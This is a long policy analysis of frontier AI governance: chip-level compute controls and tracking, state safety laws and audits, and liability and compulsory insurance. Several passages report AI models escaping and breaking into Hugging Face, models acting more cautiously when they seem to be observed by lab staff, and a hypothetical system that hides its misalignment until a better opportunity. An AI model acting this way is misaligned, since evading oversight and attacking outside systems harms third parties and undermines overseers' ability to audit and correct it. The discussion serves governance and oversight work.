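Developers train frontier models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A "fixed set" rule would let each chip communicate at full speed only with a limited group of other chips, and slowly or not at all with the rest. The owner could still run models for customers but would find it very hard to train a large one.

Suppose the limit is 256 H100s. At 40% of full speed, they perform about 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 31 years. But training DeepSeek's V3, which used roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would take only about a year, and less on newer, faster chips. Cluster limits can therefore put the largest training runs out of reach while permitting models that were close to the frontier two years ago.

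The control also works only as long as training needs fast links. Some methods exchange results less often, so an owner could spread a run over many sets, though less efficiently. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because much of the work is done by copies of a model attempting problems separately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats fixed sets and offline licensing as worth pursuing now, while researchers work on more flexible controls.

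### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The more flexible design is FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduce in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which would monitor the chip's instructions and data transfers and enforce whatever rules applied at the time.

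*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the system into new chips and retrofitting it to existing ones. One option repurposes the network controller, through which a chip exchanges data with other chips, as an interlock that could block forbidden traffic. Another uses encryption to control which chips can form a cluster. The guarantee processor can run ordinary programs, so a regulator could, for example, replace a limit on operations with a limit on dataset size without changing the hardware.

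FlexHEG would let an owner prove what its chips will do as well as what they have done. A developer could show a rival that its chips will not perform more than 10^26 operations on one model, whereas attestation alone can show only that they haven't done so yet. This flexibility requires very strong security. Nobody must be able to bypass the guarantee processor, even by taking the device apart, without permanently disabling the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described FlexHEG as conceptual in 2025.

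FlexHEG doesn't solve the problem of recognising a dangerous model. A regulator could program it to withhold a licence until a model had passed certain tests, but slow evaluations would then delay the licence.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

American politicians have focused on chips' location because of smuggling to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country.

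Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of it in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central provision, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move between or within foreign countries. As far as practicable, the mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted, using techniques feasible on the date of enactment.

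The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require new technology, because periodic inspections count as a mechanism, as do location pings. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let an American company instead certify that it still controls all of its chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random, because owners could otherwise remove evidence before an inspector comes. That seems right, since "periodic" permits surprise visits but doesn't guarantee them. The Act's effect will depend heavily on what the Commerce Department chooses.

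Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, replies that the Act forbids them. This overstates the clause it quotes, which only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. Because of the clause, however, the Act provides no basis for compulsory licences or cluster limits.

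In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

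Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November, the company announced that "neoclouds" outside the US (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that a small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. Fleet Intelligence combines this data with communication delays to estimate where the chips are. This is good evidence that location checks can run at scale, but weaker evidence that they stop smuggling, because a smuggler has no reason to install the program on a stolen server.

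Three days later, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law soon.

### Chips sold before the rule

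A control that needs new hardware can't reach chips that people already own. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continues and no chips retire, the total stock also doubles every nine months. Chips sold before a mandate then make up

2^(−t/9)

of all computing power t months after it takes effect. That is a quarter after 18 months and a sixteenth after three years.

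The result depends on continued growth. The table shows what happens if sales grow more slowly from the day the mandate begins.

| Sales after the mandate | Old chips' share after 18 months | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Double every 9 months | 25% | 6% |
| Double every 18 months | 33% | 14% |
| Stay constant | 42% | 27% |

Old chips will break down or become too expensive to run, which lowers all of these shares. But every year of preparation adds to the old stock. At the current rate, the stock grows about 2.5-fold in the year that the Chip Security Act allows the Commerce Department.

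Old chips can also train more capable models as training becomes more efficient, even while their share falls. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, then after three years the same chips can train a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. Old chips therefore become a bigger problem for any danger that doesn't require a frontier model.

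Dilution also happens only where new chips with controls replace or outnumber the old ones. Another bill in the defence package would stop American companies from selling their more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, so few chips with controls would arrive there to dilute the smuggled stock. Chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, if gathered in one cluster, could perform 10^26 operations in less than five days. In practice the smuggled chips are scattered among many owners, but nothing in the Chip Security Act would make them stop working. The Act also would not affect chips that Chinese companies design for themselves. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

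Firmware updates can shorten the transition, since Nvidia could send location software or even a licensing function to chips already in use. But the owner has to install them. A regulator could make warranties and technical support conditional on installing the updates, which would influence a cloud company in Singapore much more than a smuggler.

### Tampering, security and privacy

People who want to defeat a control can study the chip in a laboratory for months. The damage they can do depends on whether their method works on other chips. A flaw in firmware shared by all chips of one type may let anyone who learns of it unlock every one of them. If each chip has its own key that has to be extracted physically, the attacker must repeat the work for each chip.

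A control deters ordinary smugglers if breaking it costs more than the chip is worth to them. If a smuggled chip brings in $20,000 and unlocking it costs $2,000, the control does little. If unlocking it costs $50,000, the control would end most of the trade. But a government that wants a few thousand chips for a military project might still pay that much, so the control could work badly against states.

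Someone could also tamper with chips before they leave the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection between a chip's design and its manufacture, and recommends several layers of defence. Buyers also can't easily confirm that a chip contains only the functions its maker has declared.

The controls also create new targets for attackers. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key for licences could unlock smuggled chips, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down computers in banks and hospitals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several parties to approve a licence. If any three of five key-holders could renew a licence, an attacker would need three keys to forge one and would have to stop three key-holders to block renewals. A system that only reports location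 is much less dangerous because it cannot stop a chip, but a list of where a country keeps its AI chips could help that country's enemies.

Delay measurements are fairly private because they show only that a chip is within some distance of a server, not what it is computing. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including an inventory from which Nvidia could learn how fast a customer is expanding. Reports about training could reveal a developer's methods, although hashes and checks inside the chip would keep most details secret. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

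### One state's power over other states' computers

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Whatever the regulator's motives, such a suspicion is hard to refute, for the reasons Ilhan and colleagues give. The likely result is more demand for Chinese chips, over which American controls have no power. CNAS wanted on-chip governance to avoid this "de-Americanization" of supply chains.

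Friendly countries also have reasons for concern. The US already decides who may buy advanced chips, and its new rules on remote access affect who may use them over the internet. Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that Malaysia and Singapore are among the countries these rules concern, and Nvidia is applying them worldwide. Location checks also show the US where the chips are. With expiring licences, Washington could shut down a Malaysian data centre over a trade dispute as easily as over a dangerous model. Such mixed motives are plausible, since CSIS's *Trusted Chips* notes that some policymakers have proposed "trusted" semiconductors as a trade remedy, although the concept still lacks a clear definition.

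In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see international agreements as the technology's most distinctive use. Two rival states that agreed to limit training runs could check each other's chips without seeing each other's models. If both held a key, neither could change the rules alone. This would be much more legitimate than one-sided American control, but it would require the US to give up an advantage and China to trust hardware that probably came from an American designer.

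A more modest bargain would offer buyers something in return. CNAS proposed in December 2024 that the US define security and governance features and exempt exported chips with those features from new restrictions. A Malaysian company could then accept location checks in exchange for a reliable supply. It would still have no vote on the rules, but it would have a reason to comply besides American pressure.

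### The cost in precision and legitimacy

A chip's location reliably shows whether someone has broken an export rule, but it is a poor guide to whether an AI system is dangerous. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen may be used to read hospital scans, while the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face presumably ran on chips that were where they should have been. Licences and cluster limits address the danger more directly because they restrict how much computing someone can do, but they have the same weakness as compute thresholds, and their errors do more harm. A developer that crosses a threshold by mistake has to file some documents, whereas a weather service can't run its forecast if its chips are wrongly blocked from linking together.

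Location checks are much easier to justify to the people they affect than compulsory licences are. Epoch's estimate shows that smuggling is already a large problem, and an honest owner loses little by proving where a chip is. A compulsory licence on every advanced chip would have to be justified by the claim that large amounts of computing are dangerous enough for a government to hold an off-switch, and a drug company or a university could fairly reply that its own work isn't that dangerous. The Chip Security Act is also uneven as a safety measure, because it covers a chip in a Malaysian university but not the chips in American data centres, where American companies train most of the world's most capable models.

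## Mandatory safety processes and audits

Lawmakers can require AI developers to plan for dangers, write the plan down, report what goes wrong and correct it. These rules govern how developers behave, whereas controls in chips limit how much computing people can do, whatever they use it for. Officials who don't know what would make a frontier model safe can't specify it in a statute, but they can require the developer's staff, who know more, to use their knowledge. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

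### When planning rules should work

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule prescribes an action, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. A performance-based rule limits the output, such as the amount of smoke. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to identify its hazards, choose its own controls and keep records, but doesn't prescribe the result.

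One example is a 1996 US rule for meat and poultry plants. Inspectors had relied on the look and smell of carcasses, which don't reveal bacteria. Under the new rule, each plant identifies the points in its production line where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each point and decides how often to check it. A plant that cooks chicken might set a minimum of 74°C. If a check fails, the plant must find the cause, fix it and keep the affected meat off the market. Plants don't need approval for their plans in advance, but inspectors can read the plans and records and take their own samples.

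Coglianese and Lazer expect the choice of rule to depend on how much it costs the government to measure the harm, how similar firms are, and how stable their technology is. If measurement is cheap, a performance-based rule works well because each firm can look for the cheapest way to comply. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, officials can find a good method once and require everyone to use it. Management-based regulation works best when measurement is expensive and firms differ or their technology keeps changing. Even then, officials must understand the goal well enough to say what a firm's plan should contain, and be able to make firms carry out the expensive parts.

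Frontier AI fits the theory fairly well. Evaluation lag makes the harm hard to measure. Technology-based rules are unsuitable mainly because the technology changes quickly, since the few firms involved build similar models in similar ways. This matters less for tasks that change slowly, such as guarding model weights. The theory fits worst on what a plan should contain. Heating chicken to 74°C kills *Salmonella*, but a score below 0.80 on a virology test doesn't provide comparable assurance that a model is safe.

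### The duties in four sets of rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duties, and the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice (July 2025) describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply in some other way. The table compares the duties of large developers.

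| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code | Needs a reliable capability test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly | Same | Published, updated yearly | Sent to the Commission's AI Office; summary published where needed | In part |
| Report on each new model | Published by release | Same | Published before release | Sent to the AI Office before release | Yes, for its risk findings |
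| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mostly not |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle risk; anonymous internal channel | None | Protection and confidential channels | No retaliation; yearly notice to staff | No |
| Independent checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not to audit conduct; yes to evaluate a model |
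| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Separate maximum for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Only if the duty does |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, but some of their differences matter a good deal when evidence is unclear. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Morrison Foerster explains that New York's 72-hour deadline starts running once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which leaves less room to wait for certainty. New York is also creating an office, at developers' expense, that can add reporting requirements by regulation. California's agencies can only recommend new definitions to the legislature,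 so its law will probably adapt more slowly.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people covered by the law's whistleblower protections. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains the model and notices something alarming would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. New York dropped both whistleblower protection and third-party audits from its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

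The American penalties are small. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also applies its penalties only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the Act sets no fine for failing to report.

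### Which duties wait for a test result

California requires a developer's framework to cover ten topics. A developer can address five of them without testing whether its model is dangerous: following recognised standards, updating the framework, securing unreleased model weights, responding to incidents, and setting up internal governance to ensure that staff carry out the rest of the framework.

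Three topics depend on tests that work. The developer has to describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards "based on the results" of those assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use. Together these are an if-then commitment that the developer writes for itself, and evaluation lag affects it like any other. The last two topics, outside assessment and the risks of internal use, depend partly on tests.

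Under SB 53, the main safeguards therefore apply only after a finding, while other duties apply in the meantime. Legislators could close some of this gap by requiring each developer to state in advance what it will do when a test is inconclusive. They wouldn't need to know the right answer themselves. Such a statement would have been useful during the 25 days when OpenAI had only a suspicion about Astra. The EU Code partly addresses this gap because it calls for a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable.

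### Evidence from factories and slaughterhouses

The best evidence that planning rules change behaviour comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. A Massachusetts law requires factories that use large amounts of these chemicals to study where they go and write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner certifies the plan, but the factory doesn't have to follow it, and the public can't read it. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied laws of this kind in 14 states. It used a panel of just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country to compare how toxic releases changed at plants with and without a planning duty. Releases fell by roughly 30% more where the law required planning, and the effect lasted for about six years.

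That is a large effect for a duty to write a plan, though the plants reported the figures themselves. Coglianese and Lazer suggest why planning alone might work. Firms often don't look for improvements because looking costs money, but once the law requires them to look, they find some that pay for themselves, such as wasting less solvent. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, since customers want a model that doesn't delete their files, but holding back a profitable model for a three-month laboratory trial does not.

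The results for food are less clear. In the US Department of Agriculture's tests, the share of broiler chickens with *Salmonella* fell from 20% before the 1996 rule to about 9% in 2000, then rose to about 16% in 2005. The department introduced *Salmonella* limits and its own testing at the same time as the planning requirement, so they may have contributed as much to the fall as the plans did. Like Bennear's six-year result, the later rise suggests that plans lose some of their effect once they become routine.

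Both fields deal with frequent, countable harms, whereas the AI laws are meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and planning rules cut it by 30%, to 1.4%. The chance of going twenty years without a catastrophe would be 67% without the rules and 75% with them, so even such a long record would be very weak evidence that the rules worked.

Chemical plant regulation is a closer comparison. After the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators began to require plants with dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit their compliance every three years. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which had to follow these rules, killed 15 workers. The explosion shows that a plant can have the required programme and still be dangerous,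 though one case doesn't show that the rules fail on average.

When disasters are rare, regulators have to learn from near misses, so incident reporting is the most valuable duty in the AI laws, provided it covers them.

### SB 53 in its first year

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had no duty to tell the state. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California judged the incident to be below SB 53's reporting threshold.

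This follows from how the law defines a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less damage than that fits none of these. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer must complete a risk evaluation before it knows whether it has to report such deception, and that evaluation tends to come late. The EU Code, by contrast, requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

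*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in anyway, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The definition is shaped around the Hugging Face break-in and would not cover a model that evaded OpenAI's own monitoring without attacking anyone else.

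California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state was able to act, but it learned of the incident from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure.

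*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest study of SB 53 so far. It describes the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that later policy can use. The study calls the law a critical first step and says California should strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats some basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. Contributors to the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports, so they have inside knowledge of the subject but are not detached judges of it.

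Nobody outside the government can yet say how many incidents developers reported in 2026, because individual reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. The first year therefore provides more evidence about gaps in the AI safety law's scope than about its effect on safety.

### Whether auditors can keep up

An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised or whether its model is safe. Evaluation lag matters much less for the first kind of check. If a developer promises in its framework to test a model for two weeks before release, an auditor can find out a year later whether it did. The Illinois audits will determine whether developers follow their stated protocols, according to the law firm Akerman. A yearly audit of the models themselves would come far too late at the current pace of progress.

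Even checking a company's conduct is demanding. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked people who do such work about the idea. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued that auditors mostly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. This would require many scarce specialists, most of whom could presumably earn more by building models.

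Auditors who work inside the company may also become too friendly with its staff. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She and Chiodo both distrusted Anthropic's plan to keep a right to redact, although Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable. Their worry has some basis, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's report on its research.

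Audits are also harder because models can behave differently depending on the user. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. An auditor who talks to the model could therefore get a slightly flattering picture of it without knowing.

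How auditors are chosen and paid also matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports a trial with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the legal limit when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution. Regulators could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way. Rechecking would work for logs and dates but less well for red-teaming, where a second panel of experts may honestly disagree with the first.

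California has begun to build an audit profession. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have let people report auditors' misconduct to the state, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. A registry can exclude bad auditors but doesn't train anyone, so Illinois will probably need all the time it has before its audit duty starts in 2028.

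### Compliance on paper

The most common objection to these laws is that a company can satisfy them by producing documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect developers, which supports this criticism.

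SB 53 may even discourage firm promises. It requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, but sets no minimum for what the approach must achieve. Suppose one developer writes that before every release it will run a 16-hour trial with biologists and wait for the graders' verdict, while another writes that it will test its models appropriately. If neither runs a trial, only the first has broken its framework and risks a fine. A developer that regrets a promise can also change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

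Defenders of the approach can point to the toxic-chemical laws, where plans had an effect although nobody enforced them. Unenforced plans help most where safety is also profitable, and less where a safeguard delays a release. A better defense is that SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the developer follows its own framework. A company that exaggerated its precautions in a voluntary policy used to risk mostly embarrassment, but now it risks a penalty unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Companies can still satisfy this rule, too, most easily by making vague statements.

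Audits can catch a developer that breaks its safety commitments, but they can't fix commitments too vague to break. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An auditor would catch the developer that skipped its promised 16-hour trial, but would find nothing to criticise at the company with vaguer commitments. Food inspectors avoid this problem because the rules require each plant to set measurable limits, and because the inspectors can test the meat. AI laws could at least require measurable limits, with each developer naming the tests it would run, the scores that would count as a concern and the date by which it would act.

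### Who sets the standard

Process duties place little burden on the developer of a harmless model. The developer has to write documents that most frontier companies already wrote voluntarily, and it can still release the model. Over-inclusion is therefore easier to defend here than under a research cap or a mechanism that disables chips. Under-inclusion is the bigger problem, because a developer can complete every step it promised and still release a dangerous model if its tests missed the danger.

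These laws have an unusually good claim to be obeyed because it is hard for a company to object to keeping its own published promises. Their authority is weaker, because an elected legislature requires the framework but the company decides how much risk it accepts, without any say from the public. They are also less even-handed. Two developers with equally dangerous models can face very different duties because one promised more, which gives the more careful developer more ways to break the law.

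Newsom's November recommendations would change this. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to develop its successors. A common baseline would treat developers alike and rest on public authority. But officials would have to know which precautions are adequate, and companies were allowed to write the plans because officials didn't know that. Officials already know enough to set standards for storing weights, keeping logs and rehearsing a shutdown, but not to decide which score on a biology evaluation should stop a release. Until they do, the baseline for release decisions based on those scores can require little more than a clear plan.

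## Liability and compulsory insurance

Officials can't require adequate precautions until someone has worked out what they are. Liability law leaves that work to the developer. If a company must pay for whatever harm its model causes, it has a financial reason to look for dangers itself and to hold back a model it can't assess. Lawmakers then don't need to forecast which models are dangerous or decide which test score should stop a release.

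In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil makes the most ambitious version of this case. He argues that liability directly addresses the main policy problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. He was responding to three writers who think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists.

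### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, an injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) gives the economist's test of reasonable care, which is that a precaution is justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a monitoring system costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents $2 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that doesn't use it has failed to take reasonable care.

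After an accident, a court knows roughly how much harm occurred, but to apply this test it must also establish how likely the accident was beforehand and how much the monitoring would have helped. Judges and juries therefore have to evaluate the risk years later. Statutory safety duties can serve as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but where experts disagree about a test result, a developer can argue that any sensible company would have released the model.

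Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. A court must still decide whether the model caused the harm, but not whether a monitoring system would have been worth its price. If a developer that skips monitoring saves $1 million a year but pays an average of $2 million more in damages, it has reason to buy the system even if no court would have thought of it. Strict liability also affects choices that negligence cases rarely examine, such as whether to build a particular kind of agent at all.

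Strict liability should shorten the evaluation lag where it comes from too little testing, because developers would have reason to pay for more. It won't make a laboratory trial finish sooner, but a developer that releases a model before the results are in would have to pay for the harm if it misjudged the risk. The public now bears most of that cost.

### Shavell's four conditions

Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four considerations for deciding when liability works better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

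Developers know more about their models than officials do, which is an argument for liability because it gives developers a reason to use what they know. Liability does less when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. For biological risks, developers' advantage is smaller than it appears, since Anthropic could not tell whether its own model had crossed a threshold.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on the harm and on who caused it. A hospital that loses its computers to an attack may never learn which model the attacker used, and if a model costs a million people ten dollars each, hardly any will sue individually. Developers abroad are hard to sue, and so are people who anonymously modify a model whose weights anyone can download.

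Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors have to visit safe and dangerous firms alike. This advantage matters less for frontier AI than for most industries, because there are few frontier developers and supervising all of them would cost little compared with the possible harm.

The remaining condition, ability to pay, counts heavily against relying on liability for catastrophes. Shavell thought it sensible that societies regulate major hazards to health and the environment directly and leave typical accidents mainly to the courts. Catastrophic AI risks resemble those major hazards, while a chatbot's bad advice to one customer resembles a typical accident. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge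 and lawsuits deter less when defendants may escape suit or go bankrupt.

### The limit on what a firm can pay

A firm can't lose more than it has. If an accident has a yearly probability p and causes harm H, and the firm has assets A, then

society's expected loss = p × H

the firm's expected payment = p × min(H, A).

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $100 million a year. A developer worth $100 billion would go bankrupt after paying for a tenth of the harm, so its expected payment is only $10 million a year. For a start-up worth $2 billion, the expected payment is $200,000.

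A safety programme that removed this risk for $30 million a year would be an excellent investment for society, but it would cost either company more than it saved. The companies have even less incentive to limit the damage than to prevent it. A precaution that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would be worth $80 million a year to society but nothing to the larger developer, which would be bankrupt either way.

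Economists call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Even developers whose shares are worth far more than $100 billion face this problem, because much of that value rests on future sales, which a catastrophe would probably destroy before any victim collected. Some disasters would leave no functioning court to award damages. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this is the central defect of American tort law as applied to AI, since most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes that nobody could compensate.

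### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risk by having courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a limited harm reveals that risk. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI system that reveals its misalignment in a non-catastrophic way, after which its developer can reprogram it or shut it down. Ordinary damages would cover only the limited harm, even though a more cunning system might have waited for a better opportunity.

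The earlier example shows how large such awards would have to be. The developer can pay $100 billion of a $1 trillion loss, which leaves $900 billion uncovered, or $90 million a year in expectation. If near misses had a yearly probability of 1%, a court would have to award $9 billion each time to make up the difference (1% × $9 billion = $90 million). A company worth $100 billion could pay that. But if near misses were only twice as common as catastrophes, each award would have to be $450 billion. In this example, the method works only if there are at least nine near misses for every catastrophe.

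Weil accepts that some risks may give no such warning. In a post for LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, he writes that liability does not deal well with uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely. He also doubts that courts could hold the first company in a race responsible for harm done by rivals rushing to catch up.

A further objection is that developers might get rid of the warnings without reducing the danger. Stronger barriers around a test environment would prevent small break-ins, but they might not stop a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage. In the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a problem. He proposes making the award depend on how far preventing the small harm would also prevent the large one. That is the right thing to measure, but a court would have to estimate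 it, along with the probability and size of a catastrophe that never happened. Experts who can't agree whether a model crosses a biology threshold are unlikely to agree on those numbers.

American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million in damage, this ratio would limit punitive damages to about $90 million, a hundredth of the $9 billion in the example. Large punitive awards would also give developers a strong reason to keep near misses secret, which would undermine the incident reporting that regulators need.

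### How compulsory insurance would work

Insurance can make more money available to victims than the developer owns, but developers that could cause more harm than they can pay for have little reason to buy it. Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full cover, seven-tenths of his premium goes toward the $70,000 he would never have had to pay. He may therefore go uninsured unless the law requires him to buy cover.

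A law could require a developer to prove that it is insured for a stated sum before it trains or releases a frontier model. The insurer would examine the developer, set a premium and attach conditions, such as rules for storing the model's weights. For full cover in the $1 trillion example, the developer would pay at least $100 million a year, whether or not anything went wrong. It could lower the premium by becoming safer.

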